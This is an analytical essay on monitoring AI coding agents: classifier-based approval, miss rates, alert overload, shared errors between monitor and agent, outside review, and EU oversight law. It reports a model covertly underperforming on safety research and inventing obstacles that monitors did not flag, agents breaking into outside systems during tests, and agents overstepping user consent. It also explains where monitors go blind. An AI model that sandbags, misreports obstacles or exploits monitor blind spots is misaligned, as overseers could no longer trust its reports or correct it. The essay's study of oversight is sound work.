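Anthropic's alternative to approval prompts is "auto mode", which it made the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. A classifier, an AI model that sorts actions as allowed or blocked, handles most approvals in place of the user. Reading files and editing files within the project need no check. Other actions usually go through a fast filter that leans towards blocking, and a slower stage rechecks whatever the filter flags. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

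Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and 1,000 made-up attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Made-up leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17 per cent figure comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change may not want it to overwrite the code's shared history.

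Here the user knows something that the classifier has to infer, as in the "broken leg" cases. Asking the user whether they also meant the shared history would use that knowledge better than asking them to inspect a command. But the classifier must first detect that consent is in doubt.

In the study with paid testers, a later version of the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the other two numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

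| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If each tester had been able to block commands that the classifier allowed, the number of dangerous commands getting through would have fallen only from 116 to 110. Testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. With independent errors, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of six. The testers and the classifier did not influence each other, so the likely explanation is that some commands were hard for both. (If many testers saw the same few commands, this pattern is less certain than the numbers suggest.)

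Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because an AI model graded the sessions and users may choose manual approval for riskier work.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which has a product to promote, but it does not claim that the classifier does better than a careful reader. In an earlier account, Anthropic called auto mode arguably a step backwards for people who carefully check every action, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment gives reason to doubt that many people stay that careful for 50 prompts.

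### What a screen sends to a person

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions that need checking, and a monitor sends every action it flags to a person. The table uses Anthropic's early rates for both stages, a 17 per cent miss rate and a 0.4 per cent false-alarm rate. The rates of harmful actions are invented.

| Harmful actions | Cases that reach the person | Of these, really harmful | Harmful actions no one sees |
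|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,826 | 830 (1 in 6) | 170 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,083 | 83 (1 in 49) | 17 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,008 | about 8 (1 in 483) | about 2 |

In the middle row, a person who spends a minute on each case needs about 68 hours instead of nearly 17,000, but 98 per cent of the cases are false alarms. If the agents become ten times safer, the person has almost as much to read but finds a tenth as many real problems, and so has less reason to read carefully.

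In the middle row, the fast filter alone would miss only about seven harmful actions, but it would send the person 85,000 cases. The slower stage removes 81,000 of those cases but misses ten more harmful actions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well anyone could review 85,000 cases. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with two thirds of them. Conklin, Gao and North propose sending people fewer low-value alerts when their other work is heavy, and keeping every hidden alert for later audit. They have not yet tested this.

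Adding a person after the monitor can also let more harmful actions through. If the person has the final say and recognises only 13.6 per cent of harmful actions, as the testers did, they will stop 11 of the 83 that the monitor flagged and release 72. With the 17 that the monitor missed, 89 harmful actions will go ahead, compared with 17 if the monitor had blocked everything it flagged. A person who sees only flagged cases would probably be more suspicious than the testers. Still, when a false alarm usually just makes the agent try again, as in auto mode, there is little reason to have someone release blocked actions one by one.

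A person searching by hand has very little chance of finding the 17 missed actions among the roughly 996,000 that the monitor allowed. Reading a random 1 per cent of the allowed actions would give about a one in six chance of finding at least one. Planted test cases would give quicker feedback.

The same problem arises on a larger scale in searches of old records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, because a person reading one a minute would have needed about 77 working years.

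The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and no others as serious. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search that detects only 47 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20.

### Failures that earlier tests did not include

A monitor's miss rate is measured only on the cases in its test. The 52 real cases in Anthropic's test came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test could not include dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and those may be the hardest to detect.

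A different mix of cases can produce a very different result. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review* reports a test on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. The test does not estimate auto mode's performance in ordinary use, but it suggests that misses cluster where the user's wishes are unclear, as Anthropic had found.

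Developers can improve a monitor in ways that carry over to new cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, added made-up attacks to records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen its classifier. Apollo then tested the new classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those that the earlier version had caught. People had designed these attacks too, and a new model may fail in a way that nobody has designed a test for.

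The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the requirements in tasks presented as safety research, and about 16 per cent when matching tasks were presented as work on capabilities. In real safety work, the model abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of these sessions as misaligned, and the problem had not appeared in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor could therefore have had a perfect record on GPT-5.6 Sol and still have missed the problem in GPT-6 Astra.

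A miss rate also leaves out everything that the monitor never receives. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed one of the four incidents because it did not include the transcripts that recorded it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a larger gap, which lasted eleven months. If harmful actions are spread evenly across the traffic, a monitor that receives only 95 per cent of it, and misses one in 1,000 of the harmful actions it receives, will miss about 5 per cent of them overall. Improving the monitor's accuracy would make almost no difference to that figure. Someone has to check that the monitor is connected to everything it should cover, and a person can usefully do this without judging individual actions.

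### Monitors that resemble the agent

Anthropic's classifier and the agent it checks both run on Claude models. If both have learned from similar training data to treat "clean up" as permission to delete, the agent will delete too much and the classifier will approve the deletion. The classifier may do well on randomly chosen requests and still fail on the ones the agent mishandles. In reliability theory, the covariance term measures this tendency to fail on the same cases. In the photograph-sorting study by Steyvers and colleagues, it was larger between two neural networks than between a network and a person.

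Anthropic removes one source of dependence between the classifier and the agent by giving the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Without the agent's explanations, the classifier can't adopt the agent's reasons for a bad decision, and it did better on the test cases. But this does not change what the two models learned in training. A monitor from another company might share fewer errors with the agent, although it may have learned from much of the same public text.

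The best way to measure shared errors is to test the monitor on the agent's real mistakes. Anthropic's classifier missed 17 per cent of those, compared with 5.7 per cent of the made-up leaks. Shared habits may explain part of that gap, but the real cases were probably also more ambiguous. People have this problem too, since the testers did worst on the commands that the classifier missed.

### What outsiders could confirm

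Almost all the figures on agent monitoring come from the companies that do the monitoring. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, has seen some of their internal evidence. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR non-public information about how they monitor those agents.

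One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that safeguards, including monitoring, would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model pursued harmful aims. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

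The terms of the review limited what it could establish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers working this way can judge whether an argument is sound and whether the public version leaves out something important, but they can't confirm a miss rate without running the monitor on their own cases. A conclusion that rests on a model's limited capabilities also needs checking again with each more capable model, even if the monitoring stays the same.

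### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee "high-risk" AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring and critical infrastructure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says the purpose is to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. The people overseeing a system must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also stay alert to automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

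Making overseers aware of automation bias is unlikely to prevent it, since warnings and training had only limited effects in experiments. An overseer who knows about the bias may still have 4,000 false alarms to read.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the person can explain their side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

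Article 14 concerns people who oversee a system in use, and much of it is about giving them the means to intervene. Article 22 instead concerns whether a person took a real part in a particular decision. An employee who approves whatever the machine recommends contributes no judgement.

Ben Green (2022, cited by Gaube and colleagues) has criticised rules that require human oversight because they can legitimise faulty systems. If people can't do the checking a rule requires, the rule gives false reassurance, and an organisation can use a system it should have repaired or abandoned. For example, a company using approval prompts could truthfully state that a person approves every risky action, even though people in the experiment stopped only about one dangerous command in seven.

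Defenders of laws that require human oversight can reply that removing the overseer would not fix the system. These laws also make companies build ways to stop a system and undo its actions, which are useful whoever decides to use them. That is a good reason to require those controls, but not to count the overseer as a safeguard before anyone has measured how many errors they catch.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces harm, which avoids part of the problem. They also describe oversight that does not involve watching each output. Developers can look for patterns across many cases and retrain the system, while compliance officers can enforce legal duties. A bank could comply with a rule about individual loans and still need someone to notice that refusals in one district had doubled in a month.

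### Keeping a person for accountability and appeal

A person may also be needed to answer for a decision, even if their involvement would not make it more accurate. Someone who loses a benefit or a job may reasonably want an explanation from a person who can change the outcome. But Gaube and colleagues warn against giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, and holding a user accountable for the ninetieth prompt of the day would do that. It makes more sense to hold a manager responsible for where the agent may operate and when to shut it down, since a manager can control those things without watching every action.

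Appeals also direct human reviewers to the cases where they are most likely to help. Suppose a machine refuses 100,000 benefit claims and is wrong about 100 of them. A clerk who reviews every refusal will see one error in every 1,000 cases. If 60 of the wrongly refused claimants and 1,000 of the others appeal, a clerk who reviews only the appeals will see about one error in every 18 cases. Under the break-even rule, a clerk who corrects 59 per cent of the errors in these appeals does more good than harm if they wrongly reverse fewer than one in 28 of the correct refusals. If the clerk reviewed every refusal, the limit would be about one in 1,700. Claimants who appeal can also supply facts that the machine didn't have.

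Appeals do not help the 40 wrongly refused claimants who do not file one, and they may be the people least able to fill in another form. Nobody appeals against a payment made by mistake, so the office still needs another way to find those payments. An appeal also comes after the decision, which is acceptable when the office can still pay the claim but not when an agent has deleted a database.
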